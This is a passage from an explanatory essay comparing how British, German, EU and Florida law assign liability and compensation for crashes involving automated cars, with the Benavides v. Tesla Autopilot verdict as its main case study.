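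Suppose the injured motorcyclist claims that the car's late take-over request was a defect. He has to prove the defect, his injury and the connection between them, but the records are on the manufacturer's servers. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if any of these is true:

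1. The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order.
2. The product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

The second rule could decide the case if the car had to give ten seconds' warning and gave only four. Another presumption applies when the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure. The motorcyclist then has to show only that a defect, or its connection to his injury, was likely. This matters most for a car controlled by a single neural network, because its behaviour is the hardest to explain. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

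These rules make it easier to obtain the records that investigators need, but a claimant can win without tracing the defect to any person. The motorcyclist, for example, does not have to learn who chose the warning time or whether that person knew it was too short.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to change their own laws. The old rules still cover cars sold earlier, so courts will apply both sets of rules for many years. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

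The directive leaves the liability of drivers and owners to each country. In Germany, the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for injuries the car causes to other people unless the cause was an extraordinary outside event. Compulsory insurance covers this liability, and the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. For deaths and injuries caused by an automated feature, Germany doubled the liability limit to €10 million per crash.

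German law treats a person who activates a level 3 feature as the driver. The driver may turn their attention away from the road but must stay ready to take over without delay when the car asks them to or when obvious circumstances require it. For level 4 vehicles, the law instead gives duties to a technical supervisor.

### Federal and state law in the United States

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while the states largely decide who counts as the driver and who pays after a crash. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no federal official has to approve an ADS before it goes on sale. The regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts afterwards, by investigating defects and requiring recalls. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect has five working days to report it. Meeting the federal standards does not free a company from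 ordinary liability for an injury.

States differ on who counts as the driver. In Florida, the ADS counts as the operator under the traffic laws while it is engaged, even if a person is in the car. In Texas, the owner of the ADS counts as the operator for those laws. California lets police send a notice of a driverless car's traffic violation to its manufacturer. Florida's rule protects the person in the seat, but a computer cannot pay a fine or change its own design, so Florida needs other laws to hold a person or company responsible.

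None of these rules protects the driver of a level 2 car. Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla was on Autopilot in 2019 when it ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. Civil courts can divide responsibility more widely, as one did in a Florida case.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle with a young couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

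McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from controlling the speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs, Angulo and the family of Benavides, argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. McGee said he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) contrasts the case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo were not in the Tesla, so nobody could argue that they had accepted the risks of using Autopilot. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the judge also let the jury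 hear evidence of other Autopilot crashes, which Tesla had tried to exclude.

The two sides also fought over the car's data. Soon after the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have this material. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence of the transfer, and Tesla found the package on its servers. The company called its earlier statements an honest mistake and denied hiding anything. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle but failed to warn McGee.

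In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensation, so Tesla owed 33% of the losses the jury found. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the amounts Tesla had to pay. The full losses in the table are calculated from Tesla's 33% share.

| | Full loss | Tesla's part |
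|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total | About $129 million | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla owed so much for a third of the fault because the award included punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

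Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award, arguing that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla indicated that it would appeal. It also claims that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

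The jury put a number on each party's share of responsibility, a step the Delft theory leaves open. Jurors received no formula for this, and another jury could easily have chosen 50% or 20%. They could find the design defective without identifying anyone at Tesla who understood the danger. The punitive damages came closer to tracing responsibility to such a person. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and a company pays them only if its managers knowingly took part or approved, or if the company was itself grossly negligent.

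Under the new European directive, the division of fault would matter much less to the victims. A manufacturer whose defective product helped cause an injury must pay all the damages, even if a careless driver also contributed, and can then try to recover part of the money from the driver. On the jury's figures, Tesla would have owed the plaintiffs the full $129 million, but no punitive damages.

### When the road authority has to pay

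Countries differ sharply in how their laws treat worn road markings. In England and Wales, a highway authority has a legal duty to maintain its roads. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver came over the crest of a hill, braked hard and hit a bus. She argued that the council should have painted "SLOW" on the road, where an earlier marking had disappeared. The House of Lords ruled against her because the duty covers a road's physical condition but not such markings, and because drivers are responsible for their own safety.

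Florida's Supreme Court had reached nearly the opposite result in *Commercial Carrier v Indian River County* (1979). It held that public bodies can be liable for failing to maintain existing traffic signs, traffic signals and the word "STOP" painted at a junction, though Florida limits how much they have to pay. In Germany, an authority can be liable if its officials negligently fail to keep a road reasonably safe, but road users have to adapt to defects they can see.

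The British ruling makes sense for a driver who can see that she is approaching a crest, but less sense for a car that steers by painted lines. A court could reconsider the ruling, but the British government seems to expect the car to handle poor markings. Under its draft safety principles, a vehicle should adapt to road conditions and be designed for the country where it will be used. The self-driving entity would then have to anticipate worn paint, while the authority that failed to repaint the lines might owe the motorcyclist nothing.

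### The same crash in three places

The table shows how these rules would apply to the invented crash, assuming that Britain's Act is fully in force and that the manufacturer sold the car in Germany after 9 December 2026.

| | Britain | Germany | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the driver's seat | No offence for how the car drove, because the transition period had not ended | Still the driver; could face a charge of negligent injury, but four seconds gives him a strong defence | The ADS counts as the operator under traffic law; he could still face a civil claim for his own carelessness |
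| Who pays the motorcyclist first | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer, up to a legal limit | Each party a court finds responsible pays its own share |
| Manufacturer or developer | May have to reimburse the insurer; as the self-driving entity, may face a fine or lose its authorisation | Liable for the whole injury if the car or software was defective | Liable for its share if the design was defective; may have to recall the car |
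| Road authority | Probably not liable for worn paint | Liable if it negligently left the road unsafe | Can be liable for failing to maintain existing markings, up to a legal limit |

Suppose the motorcyclist has lost £1 million, and a court considers the manufacturer 60% responsible, the authority 20% and the man in the seat 20%. In Britain or Germany, the motorcyclist could recover the whole sum from one insurer. In Florida, he would have to collect each party's share separately, and if the man in the seat had no money or insurance, the motorcyclist could be left £200,000 short.

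In all three places, the man has the best defence if the car's records confirm that he had only four seconds. This fits the theory, because he had little real control. German law departs from the theory in the keeper's case, because she can be liable without being to blame, even if she was at home and knew nothing about the car's cameras. If she is liable, her insurer pays.

### Paying victims without tracing control

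Britain's insurance scheme, for which no car yet qualifies, comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can also compensate the person in the driver's seat, whom ordinary motor insurance would not compensate for a crash he caused. The insurer may pay less if a victim contributed to the crash, for example by failing to install a software update.

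The case for such a scheme is strong. An injured motorcyclist needs money for care within weeks, but tracing a defect through suppliers, software versions and training data can take years. Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict. An insurer can also pay for experts and demand records from a manufacturer much more easily than an injured person can. And where nobody did anything wrong, a victim who had to prove fault would get nothing.

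Liability without fault can also make cars safer. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a self-driving car, this will often be the manufacturer, which can fix a defect in every car with one update. A manufacturer that has to pay for each crash a defect causes has a reason to fix it, even if no court ever finds out who made the mistake.

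This incentive weakens if the insurer pays and doesn't recover the money from the manufacturer. An insurer that has paid £20,000 for a broken leg won't spend £200,000 proving why a neural network steered the car out of its lane. Car owners then bear the cost through their premiums. Insurers could combine similar claims or charge more for car models that crash often, but they need crash data to do so. In late 2025, the Department for Transport was still working out which data manufacturers should have to share with insurers.

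New Zealand has gone further: since 1974, a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. A motorcyclist hit by an automated car there would have his treatment and most of his lost earnings covered without anyone having to determine whether the software, the road markings or the person in the driver's seat was at fault. But public levies and taxes fund the scheme, so it gives the manufacturer little reason to improve its software unless a regulator intervenes.

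Compensation also doesn't provide an explanation, and a private settlement can make one harder to get. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the Benavides case offered to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused. If it had accepted, the plaintiffs would have received the money much sooner, but no jury would have heard how Tesla handled the car's data or why drivers could use Autopilot on that road.
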